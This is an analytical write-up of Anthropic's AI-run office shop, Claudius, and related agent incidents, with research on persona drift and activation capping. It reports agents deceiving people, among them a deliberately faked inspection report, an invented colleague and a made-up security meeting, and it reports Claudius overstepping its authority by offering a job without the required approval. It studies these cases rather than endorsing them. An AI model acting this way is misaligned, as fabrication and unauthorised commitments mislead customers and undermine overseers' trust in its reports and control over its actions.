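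However, gpt-oss-20b had little to gain from a fake inspection report, and its reasoning shows that it faked the report deliberately. Without that reasoning, the report might have looked like another hallucination. Claudius could also have made up the account name deliberately, because it didn't have one and a customer was waiting. Anthropic hasn't published any reasoning from the episode or said whether Claudius corrected the mistake itself or had to be told.

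Other investigators face the same lack of information. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. It notes that public accounts often contain too little detail to grade a case easily. But no agent in the 44 cases had effectively erased the evidence from its logs.

Claudius's logs would probably show much of why it gave a false account name. If the real name was in its context window when it first gave the false one, missing information can't have caused the error. The logs might also show why the error lasted. Claudius could have written the false name in its notes, or copied it from its own earlier messages, and then treated it as fact each time another customer asked how to pay.

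## The two days when the agent claimed to be human

Claudius also made up facts about itself. On the 19th of its 36 days running the shop, it described a conversation and a journey that had never happened, and by the next morning it was promising to deliver orders in person. Anthropic calls this an "identity crisis" and says it doesn't understand exactly what triggered the episode.

### From an invented colleague to an April Fool's joke

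The episode began on the afternoon of 31 March 2025, when Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking plans with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius became annoyed and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". It couldn't have done so by email, since an inquiry to a rival firm would probably have reached Andon Labs.

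The argument went on overnight. Claudius wrote that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. Anthropic writes that Claudius then seemed to suddenly start playing the part of a real human.

On the morning of 1 April, Claudius said it would bring products to customers "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius was alarmed by the confusion over what it was and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

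Claudius eventually noticed that it was April Fool's Day. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic security that never took place, in which security told it that somebody had modified it to believe it was a real person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave this explanation to its baffled customers, went back to running the shop and stopped claiming to be human. Anthropic mentions no similar episode in the remaining 16 days that the shop was open.

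Sycophancy explains little of this. An agent eager to please would have apologised when corrected about Sarah, as Andon Labs' later agents usually did after a correction, but Claudius argued instead. Its offer to deliver in person might have pleased a customer, though Anthropic doesn't say that anyone had asked for this.

### What might have triggered it

Claudius's instructions are an obvious possible cause, since they described a business owner with a home office and mentioned only in passing that this owner was a digital agent. The office shop took most of its code from a simulation. In messages that Backlund and Petersson published from that simulation, one agent signed its threats to a supplier "John Johnson". If that name came from the agent's instructions, Claudius's instructions may have included a human-sounding name too. Anthropic left the home office address blank in the published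 excerpt, so outsiders can't rule out that someone had filled in Evergreen Terrace as a joke.

But the instructions can't explain the timing. As far as anyone outside the two companies knows, Claudius had the same instructions for the 18 days before it invented Sarah and the 16 days after it recovered. They may have made a claim to be human more likely without determining when it happened.

Anthropic mentions that the experiment deceived Claudius by presenting Slack as email and Andon Labs as a wholesaler. An agent that finds one falsehood in its instructions has some reason to doubt the rest, including its description as a "digital agent". Claudius did discover some of the deceptions, but Anthropic doesn't say when. This explanation would be much stronger if the discovery came on 31 March rather than a week later. Even then, it's hard to see why learning about Slack would lead an agent to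 remember visiting a cartoon family's house.

Lost context could explain why Claudius made up Sarah. After nearly three weeks, most of the shop's history no longer fitted in the context window, so Claudius often couldn't check whom it had talked to. It knew that it discussed restocking with people at Andon Labs, and it may have filled in a likely name. Lost context is a weaker explanation for the claim to be human, because the system prompt contained the words "digital agent" and was probably in the context window the whole time.

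They may still have lost some of their influence. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models keep or lose their usual character, cites earlier experiments by Li and others in which models kept less closely to a persona from the system prompt after only a few turns, because their attention to the prompt weakened. But if that were enough to make an agent claim to be human, Claudius should have done so in its first week.

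April Fools' Day almost certainly didn't trigger the episode, since Claudius invented Sarah on the afternoon of 31 March. Even on a clock set to Greenwich time, 1 April wouldn't have begun until 5 p.m. in San Francisco.

The most convincing explanation is that Claudius kept adding to its first invention. When an employee denied that Sarah existed, Claudius defended the claim instead of withdrawing it. A dispute with a supplier naturally brings up the contract, and a contract has to be signed somewhere, by someone who was there. Each of these claims became part of the text from which the model wrote its next message, so once Claudius had said it travelled across town to sign a contract, it could also say it would bring a customer a drink without contradicting itself.

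This would explain the order of the claims, and it requires only an ordinary hallucination to start. It also fits other evidence that models build on their own errors, such as the details that another agent kept adding to its imaginary Amazon tool. It doesn't explain why Claudius's other inventions stayed small. Perhaps nobody argued with Claudius about the false Venmo account, or perhaps it could recommend a payment account without implying anything about itself, whereas claiming to have visited somewhere implied that it had a body.

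Anthropic could test these explanations by restarting the same model from different points in the logs, for example a hundred copies from just before the first mention of Sarah and a hundred from just after the employee's denial. If only the second group often claimed to be human, the quarrel would matter more than the instructions. If neither group did, the episode was probably a rare accident.

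### How a false story could end it

By the morning of 1 April, Claudius had claimed in its messages to have a body, and employees had told it that it was a language model. Admitting the mistake would have been the simplest way to resolve the contradiction. The April Fool's story also resolved it, since in that story Claudius was software and had claimed otherwise only because somebody had tampered with it.

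The story also made it easy for the model to return to normal work, because people usually go back to work after security staff have cleared up a prank. Claudius put the meeting in its notes, so it could reread the explanation whenever the subject came up. The simulated agent that reported its daily fees to the FBI had no similar way to resume work, because in its story the business had ended.

Claudius might have recovered even without the story, because people kept sending it ordinary requests. Lu and colleagues give an example with Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba. They told it to play an information broker who arranges insider trading, and at first it gave unethical advice whenever they asked. They then asked several ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Measurements inside the model showed it returning to its normal state as an assistant, and when they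 next asked about a fake passport, it refused half the time.

Either way, Claudius recovered by replacing one false belief with another. Its notes now contained a false record that Anthropic had altered Claudius's mind for fun. A more suspicious agent could have taken that as a reason to distrust its operators. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone corrected the record.

### The assistant as a character

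*The Persona Selection Model*, a paper by Anthropic researchers (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), later used the blazer and tie as evidence for a general theory of why AI assistants resemble people. The theory starts from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. To predict how a story, speech or web forum argument will continue, the model has to keep track of what the people in it know, want and feel. It therefore learns to write as a vast number of characters, some real and some fictional.

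On this theory, the model is still writing a character when the company later trains it to be helpful. That training teaches it what kind of character the "Assistant" is, much as each new chapter changes a reader's idea of a character in a novel. The Assistant becomes the model's default character, but the model can still write other characters.

Marks and colleagues argue that because many of the characters in the training text are human, a model will sometimes write the Assistant as literally human. In one of their milder examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, concedes that developers are partly responsible for the human manner, since Anthropic trains Claude to be conversational and warm.

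The theory suggests how Claudius's instructions could have caused trouble. Marks and colleagues describe asking Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model worked out in its reasoning that this was correct, but then answered no, then yes, and finally that the statement was true. The researchers guess that it had two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, one who says no to what look like trick questions and one who knows arithmetic. They compare it to an actor with inconsistent stage directions. Claudius's instructions were also inconsistent, because they described it as both the owner of a business with a home office and a digital agent.

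They also consider the stranger possibility that a model writes a whole story around the Assistant, and that the plot affects what the Assistant does. The events of 1 April would fit this idea well. A story about mistaken identity usually ends with somebody explaining the mistake, and Claudius supplied an explanation even though nobody had given it one. But this is poor evidence, because people easily find plots in events after they have happened.

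A more serious problem is that Marks and colleagues already knew about the blazer when they wrote their theory, so its fit with the episode gives it little support. The theory predicts that models will sometimes describe themselves as human, but not how often or when, so it would also have been consistent with Claudius running its shop for a year without mentioning clothes.

The theory can also explain away many apparent counterexamples. When models make mistakes that no person would, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, Marks and colleagues blame the limited ability of the model writing the character. They accept that behaviour unlike that of any human or fictional character would count against the theory, and they say they are unsure how complete it is. In practice, a critic would struggle to show that an odd mistake came from something other than a badly written character.

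The better evidence comes from inside the models. Researchers have repeatedly found that a model represents the Assistant in the same way as it represents characters in novels. It would have no reason to do so if the company's training had created the Assistant from nothing.

### Measuring a model's character

A model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations, and calculates its next word from them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues used activations to measure traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains their method, which starts with a plain description of a trait such as sycophancy. The researchers collect some answers that show the trait and some that don't, record the model's activations for both, and subtract one average from the other:

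persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it.

Researchers can strengthen the trait by adding a positive multiple of this vector to the model's activations while it writes, or suppress it by adding a negative multiple. They can also measure how strongly the vector is present without changing the activations. According to Marks and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, and could move a model along them by changing its training data, its system prompt or the examples in the conversation.

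Chen and colleagues didn't study what happens to an agent over weeks, so their results are only an analogy for what happened to Claudius. But their method could help classify its failures, because sycophancy and hallucination each have a vector. Anthropic could run the shop's logs through Claude Sonnet 3.7 and measure which vector was stronger when the agent invented Sarah, and which was stronger when it handed out discount codes.

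Lu and colleagues measured something closer to identity in three open models: Qwen 3 32B, Google's Gemma 2 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant and lawyer to ghost and hive. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, for a total of 1,200 answers. The researchers then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the direction in which the roles differed most.

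In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professionals, such as reviewers and consultants. The ordinary assistant was very near the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the "Assistant Axis" as the average for the ordinary assistant minus the average for all the other roles. A model's position on this axis measures how far it has moved from its usual character.

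To find out what the axis does, the researchers gave the models 50 ordinary roles and asked questions such as "Who are you?" Normally a model would accept the role but still say it was an AI. When told it was a debugger, for example, Qwen said it was Qwen, a language model. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. When given the role of an economist, it said it had been born in São Paulo.

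This result is the closest laboratory match to Claudius's claim about wearing a blazer, and it supports the idea that models can take on a human character when their usual one weakens. Qwen was the most likely to claim a human life, while Gemma tended to claim non-human identities and Llama was split evenly between the two. Nobody outside Anthropic can say where Claude Sonnet 3.7 would fall. Lu and colleagues also produced the effect by altering the models' activations directly, which nobody did to Claudius.

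Another of their results may explain why the human character was a respectable one. The researchers also tested versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B that had only learned to predict text. When they pushed these versions towards the assistant end, the models increasingly described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The assistant character seems to begin as a helpful human professional, with the idea that it is an AI added later. If a model loses that idea but keeps the rest of the character, it might well describe itself as a polite professional in a blazer and tie.

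### What makes a model drift

Lu and colleagues also looked at drift without any tampering. They had three other models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, play the users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual position when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened in all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

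In the experiments, a model stayed in its usual character when users asked for checklists, technical answers or edits. It drifted when they confided in it, asked what its experiences felt like or pressed it to reflect on how it worked. These findings suggest that Claudius should have been quite stable, because it spent its days on prices and orders, and even the exchange where its trouble began was about restocking. When employees told Claudius that it couldn't wear clothes, they raised the subject of what it was. That subject was risky in the experiments, but Claudius recovered soon afterwards.

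The experiments also only partly support the idea that Claudius built on its first invention. The wording of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on that message and much less on where it was before. If the same is true of agents, a model shouldn't keep drifting just because it has started to.

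But the latest message may predict the position on the axis partly because it shows what kind of conversation it belongs to. A message about someone's grief looks very different from one about computer code, and the two kinds of conversation lie at different points on the axis. A conversation of 15 turns is also much shorter than 19 days of work, and an agent spends much of its time reading its own notes and the results of its own actions, with no new messages.

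Drift matters to developers mainly because it can lead to harm. Lu and colleagues gave the models instructions to play characters who would help with harmful requests, and the models then gave harmful answers 65 to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% without the instructions. To prevent this, the researchers set a minimum position on the axis, which they call activation capping. If *h* stands for the activations, *v* for the axis and *τ* for the minimum, the model's activations change as follows:

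*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0).

Here ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position on the axis. Suppose *v* has length 1 and the minimum is 5. The formula changes nothing at position 7, which is above the minimum. If the position is 3, the formula moves the activations 2 along the axis, to 5. In Qwen and Llama, the best settings cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, emotional intelligence and following instructions.

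It isn't clear that a cap would have kept Claudius from claiming to be human. Lu and colleagues counted harmful answers under the cap, but not false claims about identity. Even with the cap, Qwen still played the information broker, though it steered users towards legal alternatives. The persona of a courteous human shopkeeper may be too close to the assistant end for a cap to make much difference. The three models tested were also smaller than leading commercial ones, and none used step-by-step reasoning.

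### Character training in unfamiliar settings

A company can also try to train a firmer character. Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model could therefore learn to say it is an AI when a chatbot user asks, but fail to do so when it is running a shop under another name and arguing with a supplier.

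Lindsey writes about models much newer than the one behind Claudius, and he doesn't discuss the shop. He also co-wrote the study of the Assistant Axis and the persona selection theory, so the three sources aren't independent. Still, a developer has no obvious reason to exaggerate how badly its own training carries over to new situations.

Other training carries over too broadly. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which models trained to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Their explanation is that a person who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general, so the model learns to write a malicious character. Developers therefore can't assume that character training will carry over to every setting, or that training on a narrow task will affect only that task.

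Lindsey's team now inspects activations to find out why models misbehaved in particular incidents. Lindsey says this has become more urgent because newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, do more of their thinking without writing it down.

### Despair, nuclear language and transcendence

Other agents of the period also slipped out of their roles over long runs, though none of the agents in the three best-known examples claimed to be human. In the first example, from the Vending-Bench simulation, an agent running on Gemini 2.0 Flash failed to restock its machine, then announced at message 245 that its business had failed and it could not continue.

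By message 970, the agent was begging for something to do, and offered to look for cat videos or write a screenplay about a sentient vending machine. It then asked whether it was just a collection of algorithms in a "digital prison". By message 1,002 it was writing a story about itself in the third person, in which an agent "listlessly staring into the digital void" sighed and checked its inbox. About 80 messages later it noticed that an email about the delivery was dated after it had tried to restock. It had its helper fill the machine, and it sold some of the goods.

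Unlike Claudius, Gemini was right that it was an AI, but its character changed from a shopkeeper to the unhappy machine of science fiction. Models seem to borrow from such fiction. When Marks and colleagues started a thought for Claude Opus 4 about hiding its secret goal, the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. Both agents recovered by telling a story that led them back to work. Gemini's story led it to look at a real email, while Claudius's relied on a meeting that never happened.

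The despair may have more to do with Gemini than with vending machines. Marks and colleagues mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes panicked while playing *Pokémon*, and that Gemini models have expressed extreme distress over hard programming tasks. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) list negative emotion among the traits that Gemini acquires when it learns from example answers, and they found that removing examples with unwanted traits often worked surprisingly badly. They didn't study Gemini 2.0 Flash, but if it acquired the trait in the same way, a long run may only have given the trait more time to appear.

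In the second case, after half an hour of silence about refunds, a manager agent wrote pages about a nuclear payment apocalypse. When a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, which might have brought in $500 a month, the manager wrote of an "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION". Andon Labs found that such language grew over time as agents read their own messages and each other's, and that it was most extreme when agents wrote to other agents.

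The manager doesn't seem to have changed its view of what it was. Much of what it wrote about the refunds was true, since the task was blocked and nobody had answered. But it was wrong about how much this mattered and whether it was permanent. Andon Labs saw no agent act on its language by trying to seize power, but in extreme cases agents became so convinced there was an emergency that they stopped using their tools efficiently.

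The third case comes from Anthropic's own shop. During phase two, Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that Claudius and its manager, Seymour Cash, had been chatting all night. In one exchange, Seymour declared "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and said that in 12 hours and 47 minutes the business had gone from nothing to $527 and an infinite pipeline across four continents. Claudius called this "the absolute pinnacle of achievement" and offered an ultimate final confirmation, which mentioned the 27 notes it had written about the journey.

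Anthropic compares this to the "spiritual bliss attractor state", its name for how two copies of Claude, left to talk to each other, tend to end up exchanging thanks and mystical remarks. Llama and Gemma also produced mystical, theatrical prose when Lu and colleagues pushed them very far from their usual character. This doesn't prove that the cause was the same, since Lu and colleagues didn't test Claude and none of their conversations was between two agents running a shop.

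Their finding about the latest message suggests why a night alone could be bad for two agents. Ordinary requests, such as a customer asking for a Coke, may keep a model in character. At night each agent's latest message came from the other, so neither had an ordinary request to respond to. Sycophancy could make this worse, because two agents that tend to agree will praise each other's exaggerations. Anthropic eventually stopped the rambling with firmer prompts, so instructions were enough in this case at least.

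The second and third cases may involve the same agent. Andon Labs doesn't name the manager with the nuclear vocabulary, but that manager had two other agents under it, as Seymour did, and Seymour also tended to talk about building an empire. If they are the same agent, the cases show one set-up going wrong twice and are weaker evidence that agents in general behave this way.

### Perhaps just another hallucination

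We may not need a theory about characters to explain why Claudius claimed to be human. Models invent people, documents and tools, and a model writing as a business owner will sometimes invent details about the owner. Business owners visit places, sign contracts and wear jackets, so these are likely inventions. On this view, Claudius made the same kind of mistake as when it invented a Venmo account, and people remember this one because it was about the agent itself.

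The beginning of the episode fits this view well. Sarah was an ordinary invention, much like the four pricing team members another agent made up for Petersson. That agent implied that it had human colleagues, and the agent with the imaginary Amazon tool also made false claims about itself, but nobody describes either as having an identity crisis.

Claudius's next false claims are harder to dismiss as a single mistake. Most agents drop a false claim when someone corrects it, but Claudius kept making related ones from one afternoon until the next day. The claims were also consistent with one another, since they all implied that it was a person with a body. When employees objected, Claudius became alarmed and tried to contact security, roughly as a person might on being told they don't exist. A lasting change of character would explain the persistence, the consistency and the alarm.

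But a chain of hallucinations, each written to fit the last, could produce much the same pattern. A change of character might also have affected how Claudius set prices, refused requests or wrote to customers during those two days, even when nobody mentioned its identity, whereas elaborating on a story should have left that work as usual. Anthropic reports nothing about how the shop was trading at the time. Without that evidence, hallucination is the more likely explanation, at least for the first afternoon, because it is simpler.

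Published reports of later claims like this are rare. The best example is OpenAI's model o3. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 investigation by Chowdhury and others, which found that o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. It also said it had made mistakes while using the laptop, such as miscopying a number because it ran onto a second line of the screen. Like Claudius, o3 claimed to have done something physical, apparently to explain a wrong answer, but it did so without first running a shop for weeks.

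Neither Andon Labs' August 2025 report, which covers more than 500 users, nor Anthropic's account of phase two describes another shop agent that claimed to have a body. The companies had little reason to leave out such a case, since Anthropic had already published a much stranger one. The agents in those reports ran mostly on newer models, and many worked with other agents and better tools, so it is unclear which of these changes, if any, prevented a second case.

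## The second phase: new tools, set procedures, a manager and newer models

Phase two is a rough test of why things went wrong in phase one. If a failure disappears after a single change, that change probably fixed the cause. For example, if Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss only because it couldn't see their cost, showing it the cost should have ended those losses.

Anthropic rarely changed one thing at a time. It replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewrote Claudius's instructions, gave it new tools and added two more agents. It did not train any of the models to run a shop.

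### What Anthropic changed

The table matches the main changes Anthropic describes to the phase-one failures they addressed. Anthropic doesn't link every change to a failure, so a few of the matches are guesses based on what a tool does.

| Change in phase two | Failure in phase one |
|---|---|
| Newer models | Poor judgment in general |
| Purchase cost always visible in the stock records | Selling goods below cost |
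| Customer records | Losing track of customers, orders and promises |
| A web browser and deeper search | Quoting prices without research |
| Payment links, so customers could pay before Claudius ordered | Buying goods for customers who might not pay |
| Reminders | Forgetting plans and follow-ups |
| Compulsory checks of price and delivery time | Instant quotes that were too low and too optimistic |
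| A manager agent | Indiscriminate discounts and free goods |
| A merchandise agent | One agent handling every kind of request |

The payment links may also have stopped Claudius from inventing accounts. In phase one it had to write out the name of a Venmo account and could get it wrong. If a tool creates the link, Claudius doesn't have to supply a name, so the links could prevent this error without making the model more truthful. Anthropic mentions no invented account in phase two.

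In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham of Anthropic says one of his team got $200 out of Claudius by saying that Claudius had already committed to a discount. Customer records addressed this trick, because an agent with a record of its promises can check such a claim if it consults the record.

Andon Labs also gave its agents a memory of each person they chatted with, partly to make the agents more fun to talk to, Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution. This may have worked against the other changes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models that had just read a profile of the user were more likely to agree when they shouldn't.

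Backlund told Latent Space about one more change, which isn't in Anthropic's report. With ten Slack conversations going at once, a single agent kept switching between unrelated orders. Andon Labs split Claudius into parallel branches. Each branch had its own conversation in its context window and shared some memory with the others. Customers still felt they were talking to one shopkeeper.

At least one later agent still struggled to handle many requests at once. Lichtenberg reports that when the *Fortune* journalists sent Vendo dozens, it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference. He doesn't say whether Vendo also worked in branches.

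### Steady profits from October

Anthropic published a chart of the shop's weekly results from March to December 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes heavy losses in April and May and consistent profits from October onwards. Anthropic says phase two "largely eliminated" weeks with a negative profit margin. The business also added a second machine in San Francisco and new sites in New York and London, although Anthropic joked that the shop still couldn't reliably make money on even its most popular items.

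Andon Labs wrote on 28 August 2025 that none of its agents had made a "meaningful profit", even with regular help from its staff. Its seven machines had by then taken a little over $14,000 in total sales. The steady profits began about a month later, so the two accounts can both be true.

Petersson's later account is harder to reconcile with the timeline. He told *Fortune* in June 2026 that the shop was doing so well after six months that it had become "a bit boring". Six months after the March 2025 opening would be mid-September, about two weeks after his own company's gloomy report. He may have been counting from a later date, since Lichtenberg puts the installation roughly a year before the interview.

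Anthropic also gives no total for the shop's earnings in phase two and doesn't say whether its figures include the cost of running the models. When CBS asked Graham how well Claudius was running the business, he said it had "lost quite a bit of money". People still delivered the goods, filled the shelves and rescued the agents from awkward situations with customers.

The profit chart combines all the locations, so a profit in San Francisco could offset a loss in London. Loss-making weeks could therefore have become rarer even if no single shop had improved much.

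### Checking before quoting

Anthropic counts compulsory procedures among its most effective changes. In phase one, Claudius tended to answer a request immediately with a low price and an early delivery date. The new instructions required it to check both with its research tools first. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes became more realistic.

In one message that Graham showed CBS, an employee asked why they had just spent $15 on 120 grams of Swedish Fish, a chewy sweet. CBS doesn't date the complaint, so the new procedure may not have caused it.

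The improvement does not necessarily mean that Claudius had quoted low prices only because it lacked information. A compulsory check could also restrain a sycophantic agent, because a quote of $40 looks obviously wrong when the context window already contains a supplier's price of $60. An agent that quotes $40 before checking has made a promise the customer can hold it to, and has to disappoint the customer to correct it.

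Anthropic compares the checks to bureaucracy, which preserves what a company has learned from past mistakes. Such checks would have helped when the agent announced the end of discount codes, then offered them again within days. With a checklist in its system prompt, the agent doesn't have to remember past lessons.

### A manager called Seymour Cash

Petersson told Latent Space that Claudius "wasn't really prioritizing financials", so Andon Labs added a second agent to supervise it, with a prompt to put profit first. Andon Labs' founders told The Cognitive Revolution about a manager prompted to build a "vending empire". At Anthropic's shop, the manager was an agent called Seymour Cash, which got the job after Claudius mistakenly declared that an employee had been elected to it.

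Seymour had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel where the two agents discussed strategy.

In one message that Anthropic published, Seymour congratulated Claudius on revenue of $408.75, which it called 208% of the target. It then gave the third-quarter goal as $15,000, revenue so far as $2,649.20 and the gap as $12,287.25. The gap should have been $12,350.80, which is $63.55 more. Seymour's figure would be right if revenue were $2,712.75, so it may have mixed up two counts. The error was small and probably cost nothing, but Seymour's main job was to keep track of the money.

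In the same message, Seymour banned any price with a margin below 50%. If this meant half the selling price, an item that cost $10 had to sell for at least $20, and the shop would still have made $5 after a 25% discount. The rule was sensible, but the shop doesn't seem to have kept to it. The Decoder puts the margin on the shop's best-selling product, a stress ball, at just over 40%.

After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. However, Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic points out that these give up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part of it.

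Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop had been giving 100 discounts of $5 and 10 refunds of $20 each month. Cutting discounts by 80% would save $400, but tripling refunds would cost an extra $400. The shop would be no better off, even before counting the extra store credits. Anthropic hasn't published the real amounts, but it suspects the business became profitable in spite of Seymour.

Discounts fell sharply even though the manager approved nearly everything. Having to ask may have discouraged Claudius from offering them. Or the agents may have stayed generous in ways nobody had told them to stop, such as giving refunds. If so, Seymour changed the form of the sycophancy but not its cause. But refunds might also have risen because the shop was selling more, so more orders went wrong. Anthropic doesn't give refunds as a share of sales, which would help to settle this.

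The dates also count against Seymour. It set targets for the third quarter, so it was in charge sometime between July and September, before the steady profits began. Andon Labs' August report describes a manager that had already worked with two other agents for months. If that manager was Seymour, it had started even earlier.

### Why the manager gave way

According to Backlund, Seymour was very strict at first, but when Claudius explained that a customer was in a difficult situation and ought to get a discount, Seymour would agree to make an exception. The longer they talked, the closer their views became. Something similar happened at the newspaper, where Seymour accepted a forged takeover after discussing it with Claudius.

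Andon Labs had reported in August that the agents under its manager never overruled or sidestepped a decision, which it took as a sign of a stable hierarchy. But an agent would also have no need to disobey if it could persuade the manager to change a decision.

Anthropic's explanation is that Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model and so shared many blind spots. Anthropic had warned in its report on phase one that agents built on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons. A second opinion is useful only if the two parties make different mistakes. Suppose each agent would wrongly accept 30% of bad requests (an invented figure). If their mistakes were unrelated, only 9% would get past both, but if they accepted exactly the same bad requests, 30% would still get through.

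Seymour was probably in a worse position than a second agent starting afresh, because when it heard a customer's case from Claudius, the customer had already persuaded Claudius. A manager from another developer might have had different weaknesses, but Tang and colleagues tested models from four companies, and all of them gave in more often as an argument went on.

Petersson guesses that both agents were still helpful assistants, however hard he and Backlund prompted them to be capitalists. When the agents talked for hours, their own words filled the context window and crowded out facts about the business. He thinks this also explains the nights they spent on "eternal transcendence".

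The same two roles worked better with a later model. By the time of the Latent Space interview in 2026, the shop was running on the latest Sonnet. Seymour had moved on to new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests. Backlund said Claudius had become better at avoiding low quotes and so had less need of a manager to prevent them. This is some evidence that the model had been a large part of the problem, though dividing up the work may also have helped.

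The two agents still got in each other's way. A couple of weeks before the interview, Seymour told Claudius not to buy something because Seymour was already handling the purchase. Claudius had started the checkout and hadn't read the message, so it finished the order and cheerfully announced it. Seymour replied that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its orders and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job. The mistake came from bad timing, not from either agent giving in to someone.

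### A separate agent for merchandise

The other new agent, Clothius, made T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, which were among staff's most frequent requests. It had tools to place an image on a product and order the result. Many of its products made a decent profit, including the stress ball. Hats with the shop's own name, "Vendings and Stuff", sold at a loss of about 50%, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic isn't sure why they were priced so low.

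Clothius made money on some tungsten cubes, which had caused large losses in phase one. Anthropic says this became much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave logos itself. So the profit was partly due to a human decision to buy equipment.

Anthropic thinks Clothius did better than Seymour partly because it had its own job, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink. Seymour and Claudius had to judge the same request, so any weakness they shared affected both judgments. Clothius and Claudius handled different requests and had little reason to persuade each other.

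Custom goods may also be easier to sell at a profit because nobody else sells them. Customers can get a Coke Zero free from the next fridge instead of paying the shop $3, but they can't get an Anthropic stress ball elsewhere.

### An onion contract and a security guard

In the onion deal, the new procedures worked as designed but did not prevent a mistake. Seymour researched two suppliers, found that one charged $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, and took the midpoint, $0.65, as the fixed price. The total for 400 pounds was $260. The employee would buy the onions directly in January. If the market price was above $0.65, the shop would pay the employee the difference, and if it was below, the employee would pay the shop.

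The contract was a bet on the price of onions and had little to do with supplying them. The published terms gave the shop no fee for taking the bet. At $0.80 a pound the shop would have owed $60, and at $0.50 it would have received $60. If the price had doubled to $1.30, the shop would have owed $260. Even if the contract had been legal, a careful manager would have asked what the shop stood to gain. Seymour instead called it "Brilliant!" and suggested using the same approach for other bulk goods.

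The agents dropped the idea only when another employee mentioned the Onion Futures Act, though they may already have had information about the law. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that models will usually identify something as illegal when asked directly, but may miss it when someone is leading them into doing it. The compulsory checks covered price and delivery time, and Anthropic doesn't mention one for legality. Adding one might have been enough to stop the deal.

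Claudius's response to shoplifting was a worse mistake because avoiding it required no knowledge of an obscure law. An employee said they had seen several people take things from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked what was missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, but it had no way to find out who they were. It then offered the employee who had reported the thefts a job as its security officer at $10 an hour.

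Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was well below California's minimum. Claudius backed down and said the job "would need CEO approval anyway". Seymour had already told Claudius that all financial decisions needed approval, but Claudius had made the offer without it.

The plan also made no commercial sense. If each theft cost the shop $2, the guard would have had to prevent five an hour to cover the wage. Nobody had asked Claudius for a job, so sycophancy is a poor explanation. Claudius had taken on a problem it couldn't solve and tried what a larger business might do, much as an earlier agent had tried to license algorithms from a university.

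Employees also tried to buy gold bars below the market price so they could resell them for a profit. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of them succeeded. It concludes that Claudius had become much better at dealing with customers who acted in good faith, but that its eagerness to please still made it an easy target for customers who were trying to exploit it.

### Too many changes at once

Anthropic's results can't show whether structure or the model's intelligence did more for the shop's profits, because the procedures, tools and models all changed. The Decoder concludes that structure did more, and Anthropic does praise its procedures and tools. But Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, just before the run of profitable weeks began. The newer model may have mattered a great deal, or the improved tools may have been about to raise profits anyway.

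The fall in discounts also has more than one possible cause. Anthropic says better prompts helped curb unwise discounts, but also that staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Suppose 100 people a week used to ask for a discount and half of them got one. If only 20 people ask and half still succeed, discounts drop from 50 to 10, a fall of 80%, even though the agent hasn't changed. Seymour received more than 900 requests for leniency, so customers hadn't stopped asking. But without a count of how many people asked before and after, nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the agents.

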